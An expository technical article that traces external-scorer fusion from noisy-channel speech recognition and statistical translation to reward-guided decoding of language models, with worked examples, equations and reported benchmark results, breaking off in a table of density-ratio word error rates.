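# Lessons from speech recognition on steering a generator with an external scoring model

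## Speech recognisers, translators and the second model that scores their output

Automatic speech recognition turns recorded speech into text, and machine translation turns text in one language into text in another. Systems for both tasks often contain two models. The *generator* produces the output from the input. The *external scorer*, usually a language model trained only on plain text, scores the possible outputs to help choose among them. Engineers call adding the two models' scores *fusion*, and they have been measuring its effects on neural systems since 2015.

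Developers of large language models have since adopted nearly the same technique to make answers more helpful or less harmful. In *inference-time alignment*, they leave a finished language model unchanged and add a second model's score during generation. The two techniques share arithmetic on which the speech and translation literature has about a decade of results.

### The noisy channel

The external scorer began as one half of an equation. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls how the speech group at IBM in the 1970s treated recognition as transmission through a noisy channel, the basic problem of information theory. A speaker has a string of words $W$ in mind. Speaking and recording turn it into an acoustic signal $A$, and the recogniser has to work back from $A$ to $W$. The best guess is the string with the highest probability given the signal, which Bayes'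 rule rewrites as

$$P(W \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(A)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the recogniser can ignore it and look for the $W$ that makes $P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$ largest. The first factor is the probability of the sound given the words, and the second is the probability that someone would say those words, whatever the recording sounds like. The IBM group named its estimates of these the acoustic model and the language model, respectively.

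At first the group did not need to estimate $P(W)$, because a small artificial grammar generated all the test sentences. Around 1978 they moved to real sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and had to learn the language model from text. They chose to count trigrams, or three-word sequences, and use the counts to predict each word from the two before it. Any trigram missing from the text would have had a probability of zero, and the recogniser would have got it wrong every time, so they blended in the frequencies of word pairs and single words.

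Machine translation adopted the same design. In *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993), Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues translated a French sentence $f$ by looking for the English sentence $e$ that maximises $\Pr(e)\Pr(f \mid e)$. Estimating $\Pr(e \mid f)$ directly would have required one model fewer, but they rejected this because their translation models were crude and gave most of their probability to ungrammatical strings. This does no harm on the French side, because the French sentence is given and only the comparison between English candidates matters. A model of the same quality that produced English would have spread its probability over ungrammatical English. When the task is split, the translation model gives high scores to English strings with roughly the right words in roughly the right places, the language model gives high scores to well-formed English,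 and only a string that satisfies both gets a high product.

So the external scorer had a defined job and its own data, with plain text for the language model and sentence pairs for the translation model. Bayes' rule gives the two factors equal weight, but builders did not follow it strictly. Gulcehre, Firat and colleagues (2015) point out in *On Using Monolingual Corpora in Neural Machine Translation* that statistical translation systems in practice tended to add up many weighted scores, with the weights tuned for translation quality. Hand-tuning the language model's weight is therefore older than neural fusion.

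### One network from input to text

Neural networks first replaced individual parts of these systems, such as the acoustic model or the language model. Later, *end-to-end* models used a single network to map the input to the text. *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) describes this change in translation as a sudden departure from earlier research, and *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) traces a similar change in speech. An end-to-end model estimates the probability of the output given the input, which is the direct approach that Brown and colleagues had rejected. Their objection was no longer persuasive, presumably because the new networks were good enough to put most of their probability on well-formed sentences on their own.

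These models build their output from *tokens*, units of text that may be words, pieces of words or single characters. The probability of a whole output $y$ given an input $x$ is a product with one factor per token:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x).$$

Multiplying many small numbers is awkward, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities, called *log-probabilities*, instead. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the token. Adding another model's log-probability to the sum is equivalent to multiplying the two models' probabilities, as the noisy-channel equation does with its two factors.

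Speech recognisers have an extra difficulty. A recording arrives as a long series of short frames, often one for every ten milliseconds, and nobody has marked which frames belong to which letter. Three designs deal with this:

- *Connectionist temporal classification* (CTC) labels every frame with a token or a blank, then merges repeats and deletes the blanks. Given the processed audio, the choice at one frame does not depend on the choices at the others.
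- A *transducer* adds a small network that summarises the tokens produced so far, and it can produce text while the speaker is still talking.
- An *attention encoder-decoder* processes the complete recording first and then, for each token it produces, computes afresh how much each part of the recording matters.

The transducer and the attention encoder-decoder both predict the next token partly from earlier tokens, so in effect each learns an *internal language model* from the training transcripts.

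End-to-end recognisers provide no clear role for a separate language model, as McDermott, Sak and Variani (2020) remark in *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion*. Engineers still wanted one, mainly because end-to-end recognisers learn from recordings paired with transcripts, and plain text is much more plentiful. McDermott and colleagues note that even when a company has many paired recordings, there is typically orders of magnitude more plain text. Paired data can be very scarce in translation too. Gulcehre and colleagues had 12.1 million sentence pairs for Czech and English but only 160,000 for Turkish and English, while a large archive of English newswire was available to help with both.

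Prabhavalkar and colleagues add two more reasons to use a separate language model. First, an end-to-end model has to learn a complicated mapping and tends to overfit when training data are limited, and a language model may compensate for some of that. Second, a hospital or law firm that wants a recogniser to handle its vocabulary can swap the language model and leave the recogniser alone, instead of collecting transcribed speech from its own field and maintaining its own version of the recogniser.

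A rival approach from the start was to include the plain text in the generator's own training. Burlot and Yvon (2019) observe in *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation* that older phrase-based translators could easily use language models trained on billions of sentences. For neural translators, however, the best option seemed to be *back-translation*, in which a machine translates plain text in the target language back into the source language, and the resulting artificial pairs are added to the training data. The translator then needs no second model when it runs. Theory does not settle which approach is better. Even in 2023, Prabhavalkar and colleagues thought it unclear whether the old separation into two models had hurt accuracy, because the models had separate training objectives, or helped it, because plain text was so easy to use.

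### Beam search

A trained generator can score any output it is given, but a search procedure still has to find a good one, and it cannot try them all. Stahlberg calculates that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe.

*Greedy search* takes the most likely token at each step and cannot go back to change it, even if every continuation turns out to be poor. *Beam search* reduces this risk by keeping several partial outputs, say the best five. At each step it extends each one with every possible next token, ranks the results by total log-probability and keeps the best five again. It stops when the best outputs have reached an end-of-sentence token or a length limit.

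An external scorer can contribute to the ranking step. Suppose a recogniser has produced "it's time for" and, from the sound, gives "launch" a slightly higher probability than "lunch". A beam of two or more keeps both versions for the moment, and a language model that gives "lunch" a much higher probability can reverse their order. *Shallow fusion*, the simplest form of fusion, adds the language model's weighted log-probability at every such step of the search. *Rescoring* applies the scorer only afterwards, to choose among complete outputs, so it cannot recover a version that the beam has already dropped.

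Stahlberg reports that a more exhaustive search for the likeliest translation often finds a worse one, because the output the model rates most likely is not necessarily the best. Prabhavalkar and colleagues note that attention encoder-decoders for speech do not consistently gain from a larger search either. This problem exists even without a second score, and adding a second imperfect score gives the search one more thing to maximise.

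### Error rates, BLEU and perplexity

*Word error rate* (WER) is the usual measure for recognisers. It is the number of words the system substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a speaker says "it's time for lunch" and the recogniser writes "it's time for a launch", there is one insertion and one substitution in a four-word transcript, so the WER is 50%. Error rates depend heavily on the kind of speech. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives rough rates for good systems of 2023 and 2024 of 1.4% on clearly recorded audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone conversations between strangers and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. An improvement of one percentage point would therefore remove most of the errors on the audiobooks but only about 4% of those on the dinner parties.

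Translators get a *BLEU* score, usually from 0 to 100 with higher being better, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. BLEU is a rougher measure than WER. A sentence has many acceptable translations, and Brown and colleagues call the choice among them "largely a matter of taste", but a good translation loses points when its wording differs from the reference.

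*Perplexity* measures the language model alone. Jelinek's group introduced it to describe how hard a recognition task was, and defined it as 2 to the power of the entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. Their first artificial grammar had a perplexity of about 7, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely words at each step. For a language model on real text, the exponent is the average negative log-probability (to base 2) per token, so a model that predicts the text well has a low perplexity. McDermott and colleagues trained a language model on transcripts of YouTube videos and measured a perplexity of 8.9 on other YouTube speech but 36.5 on spoken search queries. A model trained on search queries, with about a tenth as much text, scored 11.1 on the same queries. According to Prabhavalkar and colleagues, perplexity correlates well with word error rate, so an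 engineer can get a fair idea of a language model's worth from text alone, before attaching it to a recogniser.

### Reward models and the same sum

A *reward model* gives a response a number meant to reflect how much people would like it. Developers train it on pairs of responses that people have compared, so that the preferred response tends to get the higher number. The standard next step is to train the language model itself until its responses earn high rewards. Inference-time alignment leaves that step out. In the account of Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, it steers a frozen language model during decoding, and the methods fall into two groups. Sequence-level methods let the model write several complete responses and keep the one with the highest reward. Token-level methods score each possible next token $y_j$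 as

$$\log P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x) + w\, r(y_1, \dots, y_j;\, x),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the unchanged language model gives the token, $r$ is the reward for the text so far and $w$ is a weight.

Replacing $r$ with a language model's log-probability gives shallow fusion. Some alignment methods make that replacement. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025), which concerns models that answer questions about images, builds its reward model like a language model and adds that model's log-probability for each token, multiplied by a weight λ, directly to the sum. The reason for using a second model is practical too, because training a small model is often affordable when training the large one is not. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes a related approach called emulated fine-tuning, which derives a reward for each token from a pair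 of language models, one aligned and one not, and uses it to steer a third.

The shared formula is a reason to check whether the findings on fusion also apply to steering language models, but it doesn't guarantee that they do. The scorer in fusion is a language model, which by construction gives a probability for every possible next token. Reward models commonly score whole responses, so token-level methods have to approximate. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact token-by-token version would have to account for every possible continuation, which is intractable. It is also harder to tell when a reward model has been given too much weight. A speech engineer who makes that mistake will see the word error rate rise against a correct transcript, but there is no equivalent reference for a helpful answer.

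### Main steps, 2015 to 2026

- March 2015: Gulcehre and colleagues introduce shallow fusion for neural translation, along with deep fusion, which connects the internal states of the two networks.
- November 2015: *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* brings plain text into the translator's own training instead.
- September 2018: *Simple Fusion* returns to the language model and criticises earlier methods for training it and the translator independently.
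- September 2019: *Dynamic Fusion* proposes an attention-based language model for translation. It builds on cold fusion, an extension of deep fusion by Sriram and colleagues.
- 2020: McDermott and colleagues publish the density ratio method for speech, which subtracts one language model's score while adding another's.
- November 2021: The chip company NVIDIA uses shallow fusion in its entries to an annual translation competition, described in *NVIDIA NeMo Neural Machine Translation Systems for English-German and English-Russian*.
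- March 2023: Prabhavalkar and colleagues survey end-to-end speech recognition and call shallow fusion the most popular way to add a language model.
- 2023 and 2024: Deng and Raffel, Mudgal and colleagues, and Khanov and colleagues publish token-level methods that guide language models with rewards.
- September and October 2025: *Alignment-Aware Decoding* and *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* appear.
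- July 2026: Chittepu and colleagues add a second scorer, for harmfulness, and set its weight from a small sample of prompts.

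## Adding an external score at each decoding step

Shallow fusion leaves both models unchanged and alters only how beam search scores its partial outputs. Cho, Watanabe and colleagues (2018), in *Language Model Integration Based on Memory Control*, define its goal as finding the output

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \big[\log P(y \mid x) + \lambda \log Q(y)\big],$$

where $P$ is the recogniser, $Q$ is a separately trained language model and λ is the fusion weight. They tune λ by hand between 0 and 1, and their experiments use values from 0.3 to 0.5.

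During beam search, the program builds up this sum token by token:

1. For each partial output on the beam, the generator gives every possible next token a log-probability.
2. The language model reads the same partial output and gives the same tokens its own log-probabilities.
3. The program multiplies the language model's figure by λ, adds it to the generator's, and adds the result to the running total for that partial output.
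4. It adjusts the totals for length.
5. It keeps the partial outputs with the highest totals (Cho and colleagues keep 20) and returns to the first step.

The length adjustment is needed because log-probabilities are never above zero. Each extra token can only lower the total, so a transcript can win just by being short. The language model makes this worse by adding a second penalty for every token. The usual remedies are to add a small bonus per token or to divide the total by the number of tokens. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (Tan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) divides by the number of tokens in its beam search with language models.

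The two models also have to divide text into the same units, or their scores will not line up at each step. Lei, Xu and colleagues at Apple had this problem in *Acoustic Model Fusion for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2023). Their external scorer used phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, while their recogniser used pieces of words, so they applied the scorer only to complete transcripts.

### "Launch" or "lunch"

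Take the speaker who says "it's time for lunch" again. Suppose the recogniser gives "launch" a probability of 0.55 and "lunch" 0.45. The language model, which has only the words "it's time for" to go on, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With λ = 0.3 and natural logarithms, the scores are:

| | "launch" | "lunch" |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's log-probability | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| Language model's log-probability | −2.30 | −0.11 |
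| Sum with λ = 0.3 | −1.29 | −0.83 |

"Lunch" now has the higher score. The choice flips at the weight where the language model's contribution cancels the recogniser's lead:

$$\lambda = \frac{\log(0.55/0.45)}{\log(0.9/0.1)} = \frac{0.201}{2.197} \approx 0.09.$$

If the audio is clearer and the recogniser gives the two words 0.95 and 0.05, its lead grows to 2.944. The choice then flips only when λ passes about 1.34, which is outside the range Cho and colleagues allow. At λ = 0.3, this language model can overturn a 66% to 34% preference from the recogniser, but not a much stronger one. A moderate weight therefore mostly decides close cases and can't correct a mistake the recogniser makes with high confidence.

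Lei and colleagues compared using a language model during the search with using it afterwards. On the clean test recordings of LibriSpeech, a public collection of read audiobooks, their recogniser had a word error rate of 4.82% on its own. Rescoring complete transcripts with the language model reduced this to 4.70%, while using it during the search reduced the rate to 3.95%. On the more difficult recordings, the rates were 11.75%, 11.26% and 9.33%.

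### From a language model to a reward

Alignment researchers derive the same sum from an optimisation problem. They want a new distribution over responses, $\pi$, that earns a high reward $r$ but stays close to the original language model $P$, because $P$ writes fluent text. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give the standard version, which is to choose $\pi$ to maximise

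$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, P).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second contains the *KL divergence*, which is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $\pi$ moves away from $P$. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

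Collecting everything into one average gives

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log\big(P(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big)\Big].$$

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and a distribution proportional to $P e^{r/\beta}$. A KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is where the two are equal:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

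where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is called the *tilted distribution*.

Wang, Lin and colleagues illustrate the tilted distribution with a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user assigns these responses rewards of 1 and 2, respectively. With β = 1, the tilted distribution gives the neutral response a probability of 23%, so the reward cuts the odds against that response from 9 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1. In speech recognition, the language model's score changes the odds between "launch" and "lunch" in the same way.

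Now let the reward be a language model's log-probability, $r = \log Q(y)$. Then $e^{r/\beta}$ is $Q(y)^{1/\beta}$, and taking logarithms gives

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log P(y \mid x) + \tfrac{1}{\beta} \log Q(y) - \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The most likely response under the tilted distribution is therefore the output that shallow fusion searches for, with λ = 1/β.

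The identity also works in reverse. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) point out that any reward $r$ defines a probability distribution proportional to $e^r$. For complete outputs, tilting a language model towards a reward is therefore mathematically equivalent to combining it with a second generative model in a *logarithmic opinion pool*, an older statistical method that adds weighted log-probabilities. But a decoder has to choose its first token long before the output is complete.

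### ARGS

*ARGS*, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024), takes the simplest approach and runs an ordinary reward model on unfinished text. In the first version it describes, the language model supplies its $k$ most likely next tokens. The program appends each one to the text so far, runs the reward model on the result, and adds $w$ times the reward to the language model's score for that token. It then picks the token with the highest sum and repeats these steps for the next token. A second version draws the token at random, with probabilities that rise with the sum.

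ARGS differs from shallow fusion in two practical ways. It carries only one partial response forward, like greedy search. It also takes more computation per step, because a language model scores its whole vocabulary in one run but this kind of reward model needs a separate run for each candidate. Khanov and colleagues use $k = 10$ for their main results, and find that raising it to 40 makes little difference.

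The ARGS experiments used a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and prompts from a public dataset of conversations in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful and harmless of two responses. With the reward weight $w = 1.5$, the average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy search. This figure is weak evidence on its own, since the same reward model both steered and scored the responses, and it agreed with the human choice on only 74.58% of held-out pairs. In a separate comparison on 300 prompts judged by GPT-4, ARGS won or tied 64.33% of the time.

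Tests on more recent models give stronger evidence. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) used ARGS as a baseline, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and a 2025 reward model. Accuracy rose from 84.0% to 92.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and from 44.1% to 51.4% on the harder MMLU-Pro. These questions have known answers, so a reward model's mistaken preferences can't inflate the results.

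### Where fusion and reward guidance differ

| | Fusion in speech and translation | Reward guidance of language models |
|---|---|---|
| What the scorer reads | The output only | The prompt and the response |
| The scorer's training data | Plain text | Usually pairs of responses that people have compared |
| Score of a partial output | Exact, with one term per token | Usually an estimate |
| What the program looks for | The single best output | One good response or a random sample |
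| Test of success | A correct transcript or a reference translation | Usually a reward model's, another model's or a person's opinion |

The third row causes most of the technical difficulty, and the methods that followed ARGS mainly address it. Chittepu and colleagues note that inference-time methods differ primarily in how they define or approximate the score.

### Scoring half an answer

A language model's score for an unfinished sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities so far. This sum is exactly the logarithm of the combined probability of all sentences that begin this way. Standard reward models, by contrast, are not trained to score partial responses.

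In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved that a reward model trained only on full responses can give any score to partial ones. In their example, a reward model gives zero to every unfinished response and its real score only at the last token. It fits its training data perfectly, but using it to guide generation would affect only the last token. Real reward models are presumably less extreme, since ARGS would otherwise have had no effect.

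Their solution is to train the reward model on partial responses as well. They cut both responses in each pair to the same length, repeat this at many lengths, and assume that the beginning of the preferred response is also preferable. For summaries of Reddit posts, this raised the average reward to 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS, as measured by a reward model that was not used for steering. Part of the gain came from sampling tokens instead of always taking the best one, since the greedy version scored 2.06. On dialogue, the new method's lead over the next-best method that generated a single response and kept the language model frozen was only 0.09, with a standard error of 0.19.

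They also ran a translation test, which comes closest to a fusion experiment because it has reference translations. They trained the reward model on translations that people had corrected, treating each correction as the preferred version. On English-to-German translation, the unguided model scored 31.7 BLEU. ARGS lowered the score to 29.4, while guidance from the reward model trained on partial translations raised it to 33.2. The reported uncertainties are around 3.5 points each, so the ranking is consistent with their argument but doesn't establish it.

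#### Estimating the final reward

Another approach is to predict the reward that the finished response will receive. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines the value $V$ of a partial response as the average final reward if the unchanged language model writes the rest. Controlled decoding trains a second model, the *prefix scorer*, to estimate this value, and adds λ$V$ to the language model's log-probability for each possible next token.

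The prefix scorer can be trained in two ways. One is to let the language model finish many responses, score each with the reward model, and teach the prefix scorer to predict that reward from every earlier point in the response. The other relies on a partial response's value being equal to the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by how likely the language model is to write each one. The scorer's estimates for longer texts can then serve as training targets for shorter ones. The trained scorer can also compare continuations longer than one token. The language model writes several short continuations, and the program keeps the one with the highest value.

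However, the average is not quite what the tilted distribution requires. Adding up the tilted probabilities of every response that starts with a given token shows that the exact rule for the next token $y_j$ is

$$\pi^*(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x) \propto P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x)\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big],$$

where the average is over the ways in which the unchanged language model might complete the response after $y_j$. The correct value to use is therefore $\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, which gives more weight to excellent completions than a plain average does. *Twist functions*, in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), are learned estimates of this kind of future value.

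An example from Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, shows how much the choice matters. After token A, the language model writes a response with a reward of 6 half of the time and one with a reward of −6 the other half. After token B, it always writes a response with a reward of 4. The possible values are:

| Value of the partial response | After A | After B |
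|---|---|---|
| Average reward, as in controlled decoding | 0 | 4 |
| Reward of the best completion | 6 | 4 |
| Exact value for the tilted distribution, β = 1 | 5.3 | 4 |
| Exact value for the tilted distribution, β = 10 | 1.7 | 4 |

Rashid and colleagues object that controlled decoding chooses B even though only A can lead to the best response. They instead value a partial response by the reward of its best completion. They argue that this value should not depend on what the unchanged language model would write next, because steering is meant to improve that behaviour.

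The last two rows of the table suggest that their objection is right for strong steering but not for weak steering. When β is small, the penalty for moving away from the language model is small, so the program can choose A and then steer towards the response worth 6. When β is large, the program will have little influence over what follows, so A is a poor choice. The exact value approaches the value of the best completion as β falls towards zero, and the plain average as β grows. In this example, A is the better choice when β is below about 3. *Q♯* (2025) makes a related criticism and gives an example in which controlled decoding learns the worse of two paths even as the penalty for moving away from the language model shrinks to zero.

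Rashid and colleagues also found a flaw in their own earlier method. A reward model trained on partial responses learns how often each beginning wins in the data, and the best response may share its beginning with several bad ones. In their example, that beginning wins one comparison and loses two, so it gets a lower score than the beginning of a worse response. Their new method trains the score of each partial response to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions. It also scores every possible next token in one run, as a language model does. On the Reddit summaries, this reduced the average generation time from 19.4 seconds to 2.99 seconds.

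Researchers have not yet agreed on how to train such values. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes scoring partial text with whole-response rewards as noisy, and the alternative of generating several tokens ahead as computationally intensive and highly variable. It trains a token-level model so that its combined predictions over a response match the final reward, without requiring each prediction to match it.

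#### A reward model built like a language model

GenARM avoids the problem of scoring partial text by changing the form of the reward. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, build the reward model as a language model, $\pi_r$, and define the reward for a response as the sum of its log-probabilities:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_j \log \pi_r(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x).$$

Training uses the same pairs of responses as before and raises this sum for the preferred response relative to the other. Generation samples each next token with probability proportional to $P \times \pi_r^{1/\beta}$. This is shallow fusion with sampling instead of beam search, and with a scorer that is trained on preferences and takes the prompt as input.

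One such scoring model, trained on judgements of harmlessness, gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel" in two answers about dealing with people who disagree. Each new token requires only one run of the generator and one of the scorer. The scorer can be much smaller than the generator. In the experiments, a scorer with 7 billion parameters guided a generator with 70 billion.

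Xu and colleagues prove that this form can represent any reward. Subtracting a suitable constant for each prompt turns the reward into a log-probability without changing which responses the tilted distribution favours. The same argument makes fusion and reward-tilting equivalent for complete outputs, and it has the same limit here. It guarantees that some language model assigns the right total to every response, but not that 100,000 pairs of responses are enough to find that model. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) keep the design and extend it to several objectives at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

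### Searching for one output or sampling many

Even when a reward is exactly the sum of per-token rewards, adding each one at its decoding step does not always produce the tilted distribution. Whether this matters depends on how the program chooses its output.

A speech recogniser normally needs one transcript, so it searches for the one with the highest total score. The total for a complete transcript is exact, so the only risk is that the beam search dropped a better transcript earlier. Language models often sample their tokens at random instead, which gives varied responses. Sampling needs the right probabilities at every step, and those depend on what can follow.

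Suppose a sentence can begin with "so" or "but", and the generator and the scorer both give each word a probability of 0.5. After "so", both models give the same next word a probability of 1. After "but", the generator gives one word 0.9 and another 0.1, and the scorer gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With λ = 1, a sampler that combines the scores token by token will start with "but" half of the time, because the two words have equal combined scores at the first step. In the tilted distribution, only about 15% of sentences start with "but", since neither continuation has a high probability under both models. A beam search that kept both beginnings for one more step would give the sentence starting with "so" the highest total score.

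Tan and colleagues call the missing factor the *future correction*. They prove that exact token-by-token sampling requires it, and that computing it would mean adding up all possible continuations. Instead, they sample blocks of tokens and keep the best ones with a beam search, which reduces their bound on the error roughly in proportion to the block length. Their extra score comes from the same language model under two different instructions. With this score, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 64.0% of a set of math problems, compared with 57.0% for an ordinary beam search. At the same setting, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell slightly, from 24.7% to 23.5%.

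Two other papers from 2026 make similar points about token-level scores. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) combines models trained on different rewards, and describes its token-by-token rule as an approximation to the distribution over whole responses. *REAR* (2026) expresses a reward as a simple difference between log-probabilities, but cautions that this holds only for the complete response. For single tokens, future-value terms remain, and they cancel only when summed over the whole sequence.

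*Sequential Monte Carlo* samples more accurately. It keeps a group of partial outputs, called particles, and extends each one at random. It then weights each particle to correct for the difference between the rule that proposed the token and the target distribution. When a few particles have most of the weight, it draws a new group in which heavy particles tend to appear several times and light ones tend to disappear. This resembles beam search, except that the surviving particles are a random sample instead of the highest scorers. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) applies the method to a product of several models, and *Sampling for Quality* (2026) applies it to rewards, with extra random changes to keep the particles varied.

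The correction may not justify the extra computation for every task. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) compared token-by-token decoding with a more computationally demanding particle method on programming problems. Both methods produced usable code in 62 cases. The two programs were identical in 41 of these and differed only in variable names or imports in another 15. A manual review found that the remaining six pairs implemented the same logic. Code may be a favourable case for token-by-token decoding, though, because there are often only a few sensible ways to write a short program.

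### Transcripts and preferences

Researchers who test reward guidance lack the correct transcripts that speech engineers have, so they usually score outputs with other models. Khanov and colleagues used their own reward model and GPT-4, citing earlier work in which GPT-4 agreed with human evaluations over 80% of the time. In Rashid and colleagues' 2024 paper, GPT-4 rated their method above ARGS for 73% of the Reddit summaries but only 49% of the dialogues, with another 11% of the dialogues tied. Mudgal and colleagues report the KL divergence from the original model alongside the reward, as a rough indicator of damage to the model's other abilities. They focus on values below 10 because they see significant signs of overfitting above that.

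People can also disagree about which response is better. In the example from Wang, Lin and colleagues, the neutral response gets a higher reward because that user prefers it, but another user might prefer the other one. Two people who disagree about whether a speaker said "launch" or "lunch" can usually replay the recording or ask the speaker.

Some tasks fall in between, including translation and questions with known answers. A good result on such questions doesn't guarantee one in conversation. In Lin and Zhang's tests, ARGS added eight percentage points on ARC-Challenge but raised the average score from a Gemini judge on helpfulness prompts only from 8.03 to 8.12.

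## Subtracting what the generator already expects

When a recogniser uses shallow fusion, both the external scorer and the recogniser's internal language model influence the transcript. The log-probability of every token already includes the internal model's estimate of which text is likely, so adding the external score counts the plausibility of the text twice and the audio only once.

Suppose a recogniser learned from recordings about spaceflight, and a restaurant now uses it to take bookings. At some point in a sentence, the spaceflight transcripts contain "launch" 80% of the time and "lunch" 20% of the time. In the restaurant's calls, the shares are 30% and 70%. A caller then says one of the two words on a noisy line, and the sound fits both equally well. With no help from the audio, the recogniser falls back on what it learned from the transcripts:

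| | "launch" | "lunch" |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Language model for the restaurant | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Shallow fusion with λ = 1 (product of the two) | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Product divided by the recogniser's own expectations | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Shallow fusion chooses "launch", even though the audio doesn't favor either word and the restaurant's callers say "lunch" more often. Dividing the score for "launch" by 0.8 and the score for "lunch" by 0.2 removes the generator's expectations from spaceflight and leaves the expectations from the restaurant.

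A fusion weight above about 1.64 would also correct this word, but it would cause mistakes elsewhere. Suppose another pair of words has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in both domains, and the sound fits the rarer word ten times as well. The odds for the common word should be 4 × 1/10, or 0.4 to 1, so the recogniser alone correctly chooses the rarer one. Shallow fusion with λ = 1 multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 1.6 to 1, which produces an error. With λ = 1.64 they rise to 3.9 to 1. Dividing out the recogniser's expectations gives the right answer for both pairs.

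The noisy-channel recognisers of the 1970s did not have this problem, because they used the probability of the sound given the words, which doesn't depend on how common the words are. An end-to-end recogniser instead estimates the probability of the words given the sound, which is higher for common words. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025), a survey, accordingly describes shallow fusion as a heuristic that remains biased towards the domain of the training transcripts.

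### The density ratio

McDermott and colleagues derived the correction from Bayes' rule. Let $P_s$ stand for probabilities in the source domain, where the recogniser was trained, and $P_t$ for those in the target domain, where people will use it. For audio $x$ and text $y$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P_s(x \mid y) = \frac{P_s(y \mid x)\,P_s(x)}{P_s(y)}, \qquad P_t(x \mid y) = \frac{P_t(y \mid x)\,P_t(x)}{P_t(y)}.$$

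Now assume that the same words sound the same in both domains, so that the two left-hand sides are equal. Solving for the quantity the recogniser needs gives

$$P_t(y \mid x) = P_s(y \mid x)\,\frac{P_t(y)}{P_s(y)}\,\frac{P_s(x)}{P_t(x)}.$$

The last fraction is the same for every candidate transcript, so the search can ignore it. The middle one is the *density ratio*. With a language model $Q_t$ trained on target text and another, $Q_s$, trained on the recogniser's own transcripts, the score becomes

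$$\log P_s(y \mid x) + \lambda_t \log Q_t(y) - \lambda_s \log Q_s(y).$$

According to the derivation, both weights should be 1. This result relies on the recogniser and both language models being reasonably accurate in their own domains. It also relies on the assumption about sound, which is probably only roughly true of the domains McDermott and colleagues tested. Those domains, YouTube videos and spoken search queries, are likely to differ in microphones, background noise and speaking style.

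The "hybrid" recognisers of the 1990s had already used a similar idea. Their neural networks estimated the probability of each speech sound given the audio, and engineers divided these probabilities by each sound's overall frequency to use them in the noisy-channel equation. The density ratio applies the same division to whole transcripts. It needs one more language model than shallow fusion but doesn't require retraining the recogniser.

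For the test, McDermott and colleagues trained a transducer on about 190,000 hours of YouTube audio and the target language model on 21 million transcribed queries from Google's Voice Search. The results on Voice Search recordings, in percent, were:

| | WER | Substitutions | Insertions | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 17.5 | 9.6 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Shallow fusion | 14.5 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
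| Density ratio, equal weights | 13.0 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Density ratio, separate weights | 12.5 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.9 |

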